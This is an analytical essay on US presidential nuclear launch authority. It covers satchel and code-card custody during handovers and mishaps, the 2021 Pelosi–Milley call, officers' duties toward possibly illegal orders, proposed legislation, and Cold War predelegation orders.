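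Some leaders have wanted to do without the satchel. Johnson disliked having an aide so close behind him. In 1994 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, suggested to Bill Clinton that both countries give up their satchels, arguing that modern communications had made them unnecessary. Clinton replied that the satchel showed that only an elected civilian could make the decision. When Yeltsin tried again in 1997, the American diplomat Strobe Talbott said it was better for presidents to keep the devices with them than to assign the job "to a computer somewhere or to anyone else."

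As Yeltsin pointed out, a president doesn't need a briefcase to make a phone call. But the satchel is easy to hand over because an officer carries it. One officer can leave the outgoing president while another joins the new one. This works best when the two presidents are near each other.

### Noon on 20 January 2021

At a normal inauguration, the codes and the satchel stay with the lawful president. One military aide usually passes the satchel to another on or near the viewing stand while the new president takes the oath, according to a KION report published before Joe Biden's inauguration. Donald Trump, the outgoing president, did not attend that inauguration. He flew to Florida three hours before Biden's oath and took a satchel with him, according to AFP's *Delicate dance* (2021).

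Trump needed a satchel with him that morning because he held lawful launch authority until noon and would have had difficulty responding to an attack without one. Biden needed one in Washington from noon onwards. The staff therefore needed at least two satchels, and the authority to use them had to pass from Trump to Biden at exactly noon.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that Trump was already at his Florida club when Biden took the oath "just before noon." Biden did not become president until noon, so Trump still lawfully held launch authority for the few minutes after the oath.

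The evidence about the satchels is weaker. TheBlaze relayed a network's report, from an unnamed official, that a second aide would carry a satchel for Biden and that Trump's aide would bring the other one back to Washington. The White House declined to comment. Schwartz expected the same and thought the aide would leave Trump's side at noon. An aide carried a satchel into the Capitol that morning, but The War Zone could not tell whom he was assigned to.

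What happened to the codes is even less certain. The aide could take the satchel away from Trump, but AFP assumed that Trump also had a code card in his pocket. The New Zealand Herald wrote that, in theory, his codes "went dead at noon" and Biden's would start working as soon as he was sworn in, but it noted that nobody had tried this at such a distance. Coffee or Die Magazine thought that the Defense Department had probably prepared a card for Biden that would take effect at noon. James Stavridis, a retired admiral, told the network that Biden's satchel would also become the active one at noon.

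Noon and the oath are usually only minutes apart, but the choice between them matters.

| When the codes change | If the oath comes before noon | If the oath comes after noon |
|---|---|---|
| Old codes stop at noon; new codes start at the oath | Both presidents' codes work until noon | Nobody's codes work until the oath |
| Both change at noon | The codes always match the lawful holder | The new president's codes work before he has sworn the oath |

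If the newspaper described the rule exactly, both men had working codes for a few minutes that day, though only Trump had the right to use them. Changing both sets at noon is the better rule because it follows the end of the term. It also avoids a period when no code works. However, a new president who had not yet taken the oath would face the same legal doubt as an unsworn successor.

Garrett Graff, a journalist who wrote a history of the government's plans for surviving a nuclear war, doubted that the codes expired at all. He told Coffee or Die Magazine that Trump's authority would expire instead, so it would not matter if Trump later phoned the Pentagon and read out the correct code. On inauguration day, either safeguard should be enough. If the codes expire, the duty officer rejects the order because the code doesn't match. If they don't expire, the officer has to reject an order with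 a matching code, but can tell from the time that the president has changed. The safeguard Graff described would be much weaker on a day when the officer had no reason to expect a change of president.

The 2021 handover had a partial precedent. When Nixon resigned in August 1974 and flew to California, the satchel was already with Gerald Ford's military aides. If the plane took off before the resignation took effect, Nixon lawfully held launch authority for part of the flight but had no satchel. The staff avoided this situation in 2021 by sending a satchel with Trump.

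### Johnson in Dallas

Ira Gearhart, the Army warrant officer carrying Kennedy's satchel, was at the back of the motorcade when Kennedy was shot in Dallas on 22 November 1963. He rushed to the hospital, learned that Kennedy was dead and took the satchel to the room where Johnson was. Pentagon officials worried about where Gearhart was, but he stayed with Johnson and was on the plane when Johnson took the oath.

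Gearhart and Johnson were separated only briefly, but Johnson could not have opened the satchel even with Gearhart beside him. On trips outside Washington, warrant officers carried it because they stayed closer to the president, but only the military aides knew the combination to the lock. One aide, General Chester Clifton, briefed Johnson on the flight home.

Burr has given two versions of how much Johnson already knew. In 2018 he wrote for the National Security Archive that Kennedy had made no arrangement for a vice-presidential satchel and that Clifton's briefing was the first Johnson had heard of it. In a 2025 article he wrote that Johnson had sent a satchel back early in Kennedy's term. If the later version is right, Johnson knew the satchel existed but may not have known what was in it.

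Clifton later recommended arrangements for finding and contacting the vice president and the next two successors whenever the president travelled. But Johnson apparently did not give his vice president, Hubert Humphrey, a satchel.

### Reagan's card and the spare satchels

When Reagan's car left for the hospital in March 1981, the aide with the satchel was still at the hotel. Reagan then lost his code card. According to Burr, it was later found in a shoe. Knight-Boyle writes that it was in his trousers, that the hospital threw away his clothes and that the FBI recovered the codes from a trash can. Both accounts rest on press articles, so neither is conclusive, but they agree that Reagan was separated from both the card and the satchel. For some time, the card lay where a stranger could have picked it up.

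In the White House Situation Room, Secretary of State Alexander Haig was not worried about the satchel at first, because Vice President George H. W. Bush had one near him. When Richard Allen, the national security adviser, mentioned a duplicate in a closet in the military aide's office, Haig told him to get it. The Hoover Institution's extracts from Allen's tapes include these exchanges. Allen told CBS News' *The Day Reagan Was Shot* that he kept the duplicate under his papers all afternoon and that nobody else took it, but said there was "no security in holding a document like that in your hand."

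The satchel also could not have helped much while Reagan was alive, since neither Bush nor Allen had the right to order a launch. CBS News says the men in the room could not decide to launch without the codes in the satchel, which makes it sound as if they lacked only the codes.

The duplicate would have been useful if Reagan had died, because Bush, as the new president, would have had one satchel on his plane and another waiting at the White House. But if the copy in the closet did contain codes that could identify a president, Allen spent the afternoon with working codes he had no right to use. He was trustworthy, but the custody rules are supposed to work without anyone having to judge whether the holder can be trusted.

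### Clinton's missing codes

Clinton reportedly lost his codes for months. Burr states as fact that Clinton lost the card, while Knight-Boyle adds "reportedly." Their accounts are not independent, since both cite the same 2018 *Business Insider* article. According to its headline, "a comedy of errors" kept anyone from finding out.

If the story is true, the card was lost, and the staff cancelled it late because they thought it was in the president's pocket. Clinton remained the lawful holder throughout, but he might have been unable to prove his identity on a call. If the National Security Agency changes the codes as often as reports suggest, the missing card may soon have become useless to anyone who found it. That would have limited the danger from a thief, but it would not have helped Clinton prove who he was.

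Carter's code card reportedly went to the dry cleaner in his clothes. Knight-Boyle treats this as a rumour and Burr as a fact. If it happened, the loss was short, but someone at the cleaner's could have found the card.

In the stories about Reagan, Clinton and Carter, the card goes missing while the president is responsible for keeping it. An officer is assigned to stay with the satchel and will know if it is gone. But the president often just carries the card in a pocket, and may not notice losing it or may not want to admit it.

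### The vice president's satchel on 6 January 2021

As a mob broke into the Capitol on 6 January 2021, Vice President Mike Pence and his aides escaped down a staircase, and a Coast Guard officer followed them with Pence's satchel. The mob could have reached the satchel, but the officer kept hold of it.

To launch anything, a rioter who had seized Pence's satchel would have had to open it, work out whom to call and convince an officer that he was the president. Pence did not lawfully hold launch authority either, so an order that seemed to come from his satchel while Trump was alive should have aroused suspicion immediately. The realistic dangers were that secret war plans would get out and that Pence would have no satchel if he suddenly became president.

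In March 2021, two Democratic representatives, Stephen Lynch and Jim Cooper, asked the Defense Department's Inspector General for a review (The Hill, *Pentagon watchdog to review security of ‘nuclear football’*). They said the riot raised the question of whether the Pentagon even knew that Pence's satchel might be in danger (NBC News, *Pentagon review*). Stone, an assistant inspector general, told the Joint Staff and the White House Military Office that his team would examine whether the department could alert its officials if the satchel was lost, stolen or compromised, and whether it had adequate procedures for responding (Stone, 2021, *Evaluation of the DoD’s Notification Procedures for the Presidential Emergency Satchel*).

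The result was the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD Processes and Procedures to Alert DoD Officials* (2022), which the department released in 2024 with heavy redactions. It found the Joint Staff's alert procedures sufficient. Command center staff hold regular exercises and test their emergency conference call connections every month. The evaluation also concluded that the department has procedures to ensure that only the president can authorize the use of nuclear weapons and that nobody can launch them with compromised materials.

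The censors removed most of the evidence for the last two conclusions. One remaining passage cites General Mark Milley's assurance to the Speaker of the House that there was no chance of an unauthorised launch. Milley knew the system well, but his word is not an independent test of it. The finding about alerts has better support, because the evaluators looked at exercises and call records.

The Inspector General's recommendations seem to have caused no open dispute with the Pentagon. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2023) marks reports containing recommendations that management had not decided on by the end of March 2023, and the satchel evaluation has no such mark. However, the absence of a mark does not show that the Pentagon had completed the repairs.

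The alert procedures start when somebody reports a problem. On 6 January an officer was with the satchel and could have reported one. If the story that Clinton's codes were missing for months is true, the procedures would have been little use during that time, because nobody who could raise the alarm knew of a problem.

### The right without the codes, and the codes without the right

Johnson, Reagan and perhaps Clinton had the lawful authority to order a launch but lacked the means to do so, at least for a while. In 2021, the staff had to make sure that Trump did not still have working codes after he lost that authority. No former president is known to have tried to use such codes.

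Safeguards against one failure can make another more likely. Preparing spare satchels and cards in advance makes it less likely that a new president will be left without the means to respond, but each extra set must be guarded and may need to be cancelled. Quick cancellation prevents a president whose term has ended from using the codes, but if staff cancel the wrong card, the lawful president cannot respond to an attack.

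The handover is easy on inauguration day because everyone knows the exact time years ahead. A president's planned Section 3 transfer could work in much the same way. The staff could switch the codes at the hour named in his letter and switch them back when he reclaimed his powers, provided someone told the command center both times.

A contested Section 4 transfer would be far harder to handle because the president would still have his code card and an aide nearby with the satchel. While he and the vice president disputed who had power, the Joint Staff could cancel the president's codes, which would treat the vice president as the lawful holder, or leave them working and risk accepting an order the president no longer had the right to give. On the better reading of the amendment, the Joint Staff should cancel the codes, but an officer would have to be confident of that reading before cutting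 off the elected president.

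## The 2021 Pelosi–Milley call and officers who distrust a lawful president

Donald Trump was clearly still the president on 8 January 2021. He had lost the election, and his supporters had attacked the Capitol two days earlier, but he lawfully held launch authority until noon on 20 January. Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, was worried about how he might use it. She telephoned General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to ask what would happen if Trump ordered a nuclear strike.

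Authentication does not help when officers distrust a lawful president. If Trump had called the Pentagon to order a nuclear strike, his code would have matched, and he would have had the authority to give the order. Anyone who wanted to stop him would have needed grounds other than doubt about his identity or authority.

### Five accounts of one call

Pelosi made the call public the same day in a letter to House Democrats, saying she had spoken to Milley about precautions to keep an unstable president from starting hostilities or ordering a nuclear strike. By that evening, Petti (2021) had filed a request for related records, titled *Milley-Pelosi comms on nuclear launch codes*.

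A fuller version came out in September 2021 in *Peril*, by the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa. PBS's *Why Milley secretly secured nuclear codes, called China in final days* quotes Pelosi's words from the book. Milley then gave his own account in the memorandum he sent to Congress and again in his prepared Senate testimony, *Statement of General Mark A. Milley* (2021). The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Conclusion of Military Operations in Afghanistan* (2021) records his spoken description of the call. In November the House committee investigating the Capitol attack read him a text of the conversation, and Mediaite's *‘Extraordinary Moment’* reproduces part of that interview.

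| Account | Pelosi on Trump | Milley's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Pelosi's letter, 8 January 2021 | An unstable president | Not given |
| *Peril*, September 2021 | "He's crazy. You know he's crazy" | He agreed with her |
| Milley's memorandum, September 2021 | "Various personal references characterizing the President" | The process is deliberate, and there is no chance of an illegal, unauthorized or accidental launch |
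| Milley's spoken testimony, 28 September 2021 | The same phrase | The same, and he was "not qualified" to judge the president's mental health |
| Committee interview, 17 November 2021 | "You know he's crazy, don't you" | "I agree a hundred percent with everything you've said" |

Everyone agrees that Pelosi asked about nuclear weapons because she distrusted Trump, and Milley says he tried to reassure her. The accounts conflict over whether he shared her opinion of the president. Milley's remark about not being qualified appears only in his spoken testimony, not in the memorandum or the prepared statement, which otherwise describe the call in almost the same words.

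These accounts are less independent than they look, because Milley is the source for two of them and the committee's questioner asked him about a version that Woodward and Costa had already published. The new evidence from November is Milley's reply: "That's right. And I was, you know, talking to the Speaker of the House."

Milley's "That's right" may have referred only to his assurances about the launch process, which the questioner had summarized just before he answered. Mediaite's headline treats it as agreement that Trump was crazy, which is also possible, because Milley did not dispute the quotation. His remark about talking to the Speaker sounds like an explanation that he had been trying to calm a powerful caller. He may well have told her both that she was right about everything and that he was not a psychiatrist.

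### What he promised her

What Milley said the military would do matters more than his private opinion of Trump. He told Congress he had promised that there was no chance of an "illegal, unauthorized or accidental launch." In the committee's text, he guaranteed that the military would not do anything "illegal or crazy," and the questioner added that Milley had promised to ensure this personally.

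The version Milley gave Congress doesn't answer Pelosi's question. A launch that Trump ordered would have been authorized, because only he could authorize one, and it would not have been an accident. It might have been illegal, but a reckless order can be lawful, for instance if the target is a military base and the country is already at war. Milley says he kept his description general because he was on an unclassified line, which may explain why he did not go into this.

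The committee's version answers Pelosi's question, but Milley had no power to keep that promise. No rule lets an officer refuse a lawful order because it is crazy, and the chairman is not in the chain of command. If Trump had insisted on a lawful but reckless strike, Milley could only have argued with him.

According to the same part of his memorandum, Milley told Pelosi that the president is the sole authority for launching nuclear weapons, "but he doesn't launch them alone." This is true in that other people have to take the call, write the message and turn the keys. The political scientist Peter Feaver told senators in 2017 that many people would have to cooperate and that their questions would slow the process down.

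But Pelosi could easily have taken Milley's sentence to mean that somebody else had to consent to a launch, when the president only needs other people's help to carry it out.

### A required conference with no votes

Milley's memorandum describes the decision conference as required, partly so that participants can discuss "legality and proportionality." The Congressional Research Service mentions the same conference in its briefing but does not treat it as a limit on the president, who needs nobody's agreement. Both accounts can be true if the staff must hold the conference but its participants have no vote on the decision.

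The harder case is a president who reads the code, names a strike option and hangs up before the defense secretary or any lawyer has joined. Milley's description suggests that the duty officer would probably have to send the order anyway. He says communications between the president and the commanders pass through the chairman "unless otherwise directed," under a plan that Trump had signed. A statute makes the chairman an adviser, but Milley cites presidential and Defense Department directives as the basis for the chairman's part in a nuclear decision. A president can change his own directives and could probably waive them on the phone, though an officer would be entitled to ask whether he meant to.

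### The meeting after the call

After speaking to Pelosi, Milley called a short meeting in his office. According to him, the attendees included the vice chairman, the watch officer from the National Military Command Center, and the Joint Staff's director and heads of intelligence and operations. He wrote that the purpose was "to refresh on these procedures," which the staff practise every day, and that he was not trying to change the process or insert himself into the chain of command.

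Knight-Boyle's account is more pointed: Milley advised officials in the nuclear command system to call him if the president gave a nuclear order. In Woodward and Costa's book, which gives a stronger version still, Milley tells the officers to follow the procedure whatever anyone tells them, reminds them that he is part of it, and has each of them confirm that they understand.

Whether Milley's instruction was a refresher or an extra check depends on what the procedures already required of the watch officer. If they required him to bring the chairman into the conference, Milley was reminding him of his job. If they allowed him to go ahead when the chairman could not be found, an instruction to call Milley first would have added a step, and with missiles on the way that step could have used up time the president needed.

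Some details favour Milley. A general who wanted a secret veto probably would not have announced it to a room of senior officers. Five teams take turns running the command center, and apparently only one watch officer was there, so a new rule would have needed a written order or another reliable way of reaching the other four teams. No such order has become public. The chairman's office also writes the emergency procedures, so Milley could have proposed a formal change if he had wanted one.

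However, people who practise a procedure daily do not usually need their most senior officer to take them through it. Milley held the meeting because Speaker Pelosi had just told him that she feared the president's orders. He says he immediately told the acting defense secretary, Christopher Miller, about her call, but he does not say he told Miller about the meeting.

Milley most likely repeated the existing rules to make sure that nobody left him out. This made it more likely that a senior officer would question a sudden order from Trump, which the rules allow. It would have created an extra check only if the officers had come away thinking that they needed Milley's agreement, and he doesn't ask for that in any of these accounts.

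### What an officer may do

The best public evidence on this comes from General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command. He testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in November 2017, after Trump had threatened North Korea with "fire and fury." The committee's chairman, Bob Corker, opened the hearing by noting that neither chamber's foreign affairs committee had met on the subject since 1976 (*Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, 2019).

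Kehler said that as a commander he had to give military advice, raise any concerns, and then either follow a legal order or refuse an illegal one. The first two obligations cause little trouble, since an officer who asks what is going on is doing his job.

In the exchanges published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2019), Senator Corker asked Kehler about a call "out of the blue" that had not gone through the National Security Council. Kehler said he had never thought that orders had to go through the council. Senator Ron Johnson asked whether an order that had skipped the process would be illegal. Kehler said no, and that the officer would have to work out whether it was legal. A president who ignores the process gives officers good reason to question an order, but not to disobey it.

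**Delay** is the next step. Kehler said he would have told the president, "I have a question about this," and "I am not ready to proceed." When Johnson asked what would happen then, Kehler replied, "I do not know exactly." He could imagine saying "Wait. Stop." even when time was short. But he agreed that a president facing an imminent attack has almost absolute authority. He said that once sensors detect an attack, officers turn to a "playbook" that lawyers have already checked.

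An officer can easily defend a delay while he is still learning something from it. If he keeps asking questions after he has his answers, he is refusing the order without admitting it. According to Knight-Boyle, the possible penalties for disobeying a lawful order include five years' confinement in peacetime and death in wartime.

Officers are legally required to refuse an illegal order. Kehler (2017) wrote in *Statement of General C. Robert Kehler* that service members must "question (and ultimately refuse)" illegal orders and orders that do not come from appropriate authority. The second ground would matter if two people claimed the presidency, but it did not apply to Trump, whose authority nobody in the military disputed.

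That leaves the law of armed conflict, which also applies to nuclear weapons. A strike must be militarily necessary and distinguish military targets from civilians, and its likely harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military gain. Senator Ben Cardin asked Kehler whether he would have disobeyed a presidential order for a nuclear first strike that failed the proportionality test. Kehler said yes, though he expected "a very difficult conversation" first.

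This safeguard is real but narrow. Lawyers review the strike options as planners write them, so any option a president picks from the book already has lawyers' approval in principle. Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official, told Knight-Boyle he thought a strike that killed seven million Russian civilians could be proportionate if planners could show it would save 170 million Americans. That is a loose version of the rule, which usually weighs civilian deaths against military advantage, and other lawyers would dispute it. But an officer with minutes to decide would find it hard to call such an order plainly illegal.

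Weaver worried about a president who is "erratic in a war," because war makes many more strikes arguably legal. He was not very worried about one who goes mad in peacetime and orders an attack. Pelosi feared an unprovoked attack of that second kind, and there the law gives officers their best grounds for refusal.

An officer could also object on constitutional grounds. Brian McKeon, a former acting under secretary of defense, told the same 2017 hearing that Congress would have to authorize any war the United States started with Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. On that view, a nuclear strike on China in January 2021 with no attack coming would have been unlawful whatever the target. But McKeon accepted that a president can act against an imminent attack, and that presidents of both parties have claimed much wider powers. A colonel at the Pentagon who raised this objection would be taking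 sides in a dispute that Congress and presidents have never settled.

Launch crews cannot judge an order's legality, so a refusal would have to come from the command center or the head of Strategic Command. These officers can call lawyers, but most are not lawyers, and one who refuses an order that turns out to be lawful is personally punished.

The Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. That seems right, because a general who suggests a smaller strike on a different target is still giving advice, and the president can accept it without embarrassment. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that he could not imagine officers answering an illegal order with "You got it, boss," though he admitted it was possible in theory.

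Resignation does almost nothing to stop a launch. The officer's deputy would take the next call, and a resignation takes effect only when the officer's superiors accept it. Resigning weeks earlier might warn the public about a president, but it would also remove someone who might have asked the right questions. Milley told senators at the September 2021 hearing that it would be an act of political defiance for an officer to resign because a president had rejected his advice.

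### Two precedents under Nixon

Senior officials had worried about a president's orders before Milley. In 1974, as Richard Nixon's presidency was collapsing, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told military officials to seek approval from him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger if Nixon ordered a nuclear launch. Knight-Boyle's one-sentence account cites a 2014 newspaper obituary of Schlesinger, and no written order from Schlesinger has surfaced.

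The exact wording would matter because "tell me if he calls" would have been a request for information, while "get my approval" would have made a launch depend on a second person's consent. If the story is accurate, Schlesinger went well beyond what Milley did. Schlesinger was at least in the chain of command, but Kissinger was not. Knight-Boyle points out that officers would not have been obliged to follow such an instruction. Nixon resigned without ordering a strike, so whether they would have followed it was never tested.

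The alert of October 1973 is much better documented. During the Arab-Israeli war, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev warned Nixon that he might send forces to the region unilaterally. Kissinger, Schlesinger and other officials met late that night in the White House Situation Room and raised US forces around the world to Defcon 3, two steps above the ordinary level. Nixon stayed upstairs. Kissinger described the meeting in his memoirs, and the government has since declassified notes by Admiral Thomas Moorer, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs. It is still unclear how much Nixon had approved beforehand through Alexander Haig, his chief of staff. Nixon told reporters on 26 October that he had ordered the alert himself.

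Like Caspar Weinberger's smaller alert in 1981, the 1973 alert raised readiness but did not breach the president's sole authority. But it shows that officials who work around a president are not always cautious, since they raised the risk of a confrontation with the Soviet Union while the president was absent from the meeting.

### Whether such steps breach civilian control

The case for Milley is that he made the president more likely to hear advice before making an irreversible decision. Earlier presidential directives had given the chairman that job. He did not disobey any order, and the officers could still have carried out a strike if Trump had called with a good reason for one. The lawful remedy for an unfit president, a Section 4 transfer, would have been too slow to stop a sudden order.

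Milley's critics can reply that he was an unelected general and Trump was an elected president, lawfully in office. Milley nonetheless gave Pelosi, who led the opposing party in the House, a private guarantee about how the military would treat Trump's orders. In his prepared testimony, Milley wrote that the military "has no role in politics." His promise to prevent anything "crazy" does not fit well with that, because someone has to decide what is crazy, and the next general who distrusts a president may have worse judgment or motives.

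Some of the people who most want to limit the president's power share this concern. Senator Ed Markey told the 2017 hearing that he did not think the country should be "trusting the generals to be a check on the President." Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, who proposed that cabinet officers certify orders for first use, called a solution that depends on military disobedience without clear legal backing "both unreliable and fraught with bad constitutional and policy implications." It is unreliable because the public can't know in advance whether the officer on duty will obey.

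Kehler warned in his written testimony of the opposite risk, that conflicting signals could cause "confusion, or paralysis in the operating forces at a critical moment." If officers believed that Milley had to approve an order, and a real attack killed him or cut him off, they might wait for approval he could not give.

One test of whether officials acted acceptably is whether a lawful order would still go out if the president insisted on it after hearing their advice. Advising him leaves his sole authority intact, but a general or secretary who stops the order because he disagrees with it has taken a share of the president's power. Milley's meeting passes this test on the published evidence. His promise to Pelosi fails it, if he meant it literally, and so does Schlesinger's reported instruction.

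Milley's critics also point to his call that day to General Li, his Chinese counterpart. Knight-Boyle describes it as reassurance that the United States was not planning a nuclear attack. Milley told the Senate Armed Services Committee that intelligence showed the Chinese feared an attack and that he was certain Trump did not intend one. He did not specify a nuclear attack. Eleven people joined him on the call, and he told the secretary of state and the White House chief of staff about it afterwards. The call did not affect how anyone at the command center would have treated an order from Trump.

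### Bills to limit sole authority

Congress could give officers the clear legal backing they lack. If a statute made a certain kind of order illegal, an officer could refuse it without judging the president's state of mind or guessing how many civilians a strike would kill. Bills from the 2025–2026 Congress take three approaches.

| Bill | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act (H.R. 669, S. 192) | Require Congress to approve a nuclear first strike | Unclear when an attack is imminent |
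| Nuclear First-Strike Security Act (H.R. 3564) | Require the defense secretary to certify an order for a first strike | The president appoints the secretary, and war is exempt |
| No-first-use bills (H.R. 2603, S. 1219) | Make it US policy not to use nuclear weapons first | Gives up a threat that allies may rely on |

The Congressional Research Service also lists H.R. 8902, which would have required the defense secretary to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order if Congress had not declared war. ProPublica's *H.R.8902* (2022) shows that Elissa Slotkin introduced the bill in September 2022 and that it went no further than committee referral.

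The first bill, from Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, would have addressed Pelosi's fear best. An officer ordered to carry out an unprovoked strike would only need to know whether Congress had approved one, and he would already know that. Knight-Boyle objects that the line between a first strike and a response to an imminent attack is unclear, and that presidents often use force without asking Congress. She also thinks that limiting a commander in chief's choice of weapons in the middle of a war could be unconstitutional. These problems are serious in a crisis that builds up over weeks but much less so for a strike ordered when there is no crisis, and a narrower bill could cover that case alone.

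Representative Scott Peters's bill, the second in the table, relies on people closer to the president. Congress.wiki's *The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025* explains that the bill would cut off federal funds for a first-use strike unless the president decided on one and the defense secretary certified it within seven days. A strike would count as first use unless the secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs jointly confirmed that the other country had already attacked the United States or an ally with nuclear weapons. This would give the chairman a statutory role in the decision, which Milley did not have.

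The bill's effect depends on when the seven days run. If the secretary must certify before the strike, he has something close to a veto. If he can certify a week afterwards, the requirement is only a formality, because the war has already started. The bill makes exceptions for war, for a response to a nuclear attack and for incoming missiles. The last two let the president retaliate quickly. The exception for war means the requirement wouldn't apply to an erratic wartime president, the case that worries Weaver most.

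The choice of certifier is also a problem. In January 2021 the certifier would have been Miller, whom Trump had installed two months earlier after firing his predecessor. If the secretary refused, a president could fire him and try the deputy, though that would at least take time and attract attention. Knight-Boyle objects instead that giving an unelected official an effective veto is constitutionally and democratically wrong. The two objections can't be equally strong for the same secretary, since the first assumes he will give in and the second assumes he will refuse. But Congress would have to write the law without knowing which kind of secretary would be in office.

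When a senator asked McKeon in 2017 whether any policy could limit the president without weakening deterrence, McKeon answered, "I think hard cases make bad law." All three witnesses urged caution, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Examines Launch Authority*. That caution makes most sense for retaliation, where losing a few minutes could leave the president unable to respond. None of the three approaches in the table is meant to restrict retaliation, and asking Congress about an unprovoked first strike seems unlikely to tempt an enemy to attack.

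None of these bills is close to becoming law, and all will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), updated on 19 November, describes nuclear provisions in the House and Senate defense bills for fiscal year 2027, but those provisions concern reports and briefings. The paper mentions no bill on launch authority, though it mainly covers dealings with other nuclear powers. The incoming Democratic majorities could pass such a bill, but Trump could veto it.

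Knight-Boyle cites a 2023 poll by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carnegie Corporation in which 61 percent of Americans were somewhat or very uncomfortable with sole authority, but she doubts that any president will limit his own power. A president could do so without Congress, for instance by directing that no first strike go ahead until the defense secretary and a lawyer had joined the call. The next president could cancel that directive on taking office.

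## Standing orders and machines when no president can be reached

The oldest way to deal with doubt about who can order a launch is predelegation, in which a president permits commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances. A general who has lost contact with Washington then needs to establish only that an attack has happened and that he cannot reach anyone above him, without working out who has succeeded a dead president. He has a fair chance of answering both questions of fact from a bunker.

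### Eisenhower's instructions

Harry Truman's rule that the president decides on each use of atomic weapons lasted less than eight years before Dwight Eisenhower loosened it. Eisenhower's 1956 *Basic National Security Policy* (NSC 5602/1), reproduced on the website The President and the Bomb, left the decision with the president but allowed him to authorize use in advance. The first standing authorizations took effect that year and covered air defense weapons.

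Eisenhower signed a broader authorization in May 1957. A draft from that February, *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (1957), limited commanders to necessary weapons and military targets and required them to report any use to the president immediately. The detailed instructions took until late 1959, partly because Eisenhower kept tightening the wording so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation."

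At a meeting in June 1958, Eisenhower objected that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out." According to the National Security Archive, he did not want officers such as the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe to receive this authority without his specific approval. Only six or seven top commanders were to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had not shown them to anyone else. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, expected allied governments to find out anyway and perhaps try to expel American forces.

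*First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr 2001) reproduces the instructions with some passages still blacked out. The instructions covered a nuclear attack on the United States, a submarine firing missiles at it, an attack on a major American force, and a major assault on foreign territory that such a force occupied. For forces overseas, they mostly did not distinguish nuclear attacks from conventional ones. If Soviet-bloc armies had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks, the US commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war without asking anyone.

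The permission lasted only until a commander could communicate "with the President, or other person empowered to act in his stead." This clause brings back the question of who holds the president's powers, which predelegation was supposed to avoid. Suppose a secretary of state reaches a commander after an attack and orders him to hold fire. If the secretary is the lawful successor, the commander's permission has ended. If the Speaker of the House is alive and has already resigned from Congress, the secretary may have no power to stop the commander. A commander who rejected the secretary's claim could conclude that his permission was still in force, and he would then be deciding for himself who was president.

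The Joint Chiefs' orders to the Strategic Air Command were stricter about confirming an attack. The heavily censored *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, published by the Office of the Historian, required the commander to confirm, through procedures the president had approved, that a nuclear attack had "in fact occurred." The published passages contain no similar procedure for confirming who had succeeded the president.

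### The Furtherance orders

By 1964 the instructions had a code name, Furtherance. Lyndon Johnson had inherited them from John F. Kennedy and discussed an updated version with the Joint Chiefs of Staff on 4 March that year. According to notes taken by his aide General Chester Clifton, the vice president would be in charge if commanders were "unable to get President," and if there was no vice president, "the power is in McNamara's hands." Robert McNamara was the defense secretary.

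The United States had no vice president that March, so the Speaker of the House was next in line under the succession law. In *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, Burr (2012) observes that Johnson's plan was "not strictly by the book" and suggests that Johnson's advisers were thinking of the National Command Authority, meaning the president and the defense secretary. Caspar Weinberger claimed "command authority" on much the same basis 17 years later, when Ronald Reagan was in surgery.

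If Johnson was alive but out of reach, the 1964 arrangement could be defended as delegating a military decision rather than naming a successor. But if he had died, the Speaker could have become acting president and taken the decision back. Clifton's notes do not cover that case.

Predelegation also depends on the permission outlasting the president who gave it. If Kennedy's permission was personal, it ended when he died, which is when commanders might have needed it. The more sensible view is that it belonged to the office, like other presidential orders, which normally stay in force until a later president cancels them. Johnson approved the updated version on 26 March, writing that he understood it to be "basically the same" as Eisenhower's.

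The orders applied if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. The government has released only a heavily censored copy of the 1964 text. The best description is in the National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting* (1968), which records a White House discussion on 14 October 1968. Clark Clifford, who had succeeded McNamara, told Johnson that the purpose was "to prevent a breakdown in the chain of command." He said that under the existing orders, an attack would bring a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China.

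The orders applied regardless of the size of the attack or who had launched it. They called for a nuclear response even to a conventional attack, and an accidental launch could bring a full nuclear response. If a single stray Soviet missile had destroyed Washington while the president was there, American commanders would have had orders to carry out the plan's full attack on both the Soviet Union and a second country that had done nothing.

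From the early 1960s, the main nuclear war plan let a living president hold back strikes on a particular country. This change followed General David Shoup's complaint that it would be "unfair" to attack China if China had not started the war. Burr concludes that the 1964 Furtherance orders apparently had no such option for China.

Clifford proposed three changes.

| Subject | Orders before October 1968 | Clifford's proposal |
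|---|---|---|
| Target of a nuclear response | The Soviet Union and China together | Either country, with a limited response possible |
| Response to a conventional attack | Nuclear | Conventional |
| Papers sent to commanders | One document | Two documents |

The second document summarized agreements with foreign governments about nuclear weapons. It showed commanders where the United States had stockpiles or bases and whom it had promised to consult.

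Clifford told Johnson, "We all recommend this," and explained that an attack might be accidental and that a full response would not always be right. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, called the change essential and added, "This was dangerous." General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said he had consulted all the chiefs and commanders, and the heads of the Air Force, the Marines and the Navy said they concurred. The notes record no objections, but they give no reasons from the officers and do not quote Secretary of State Dean Rusk, so it is unclear whether everyone shared Clifford's worry about accidents.

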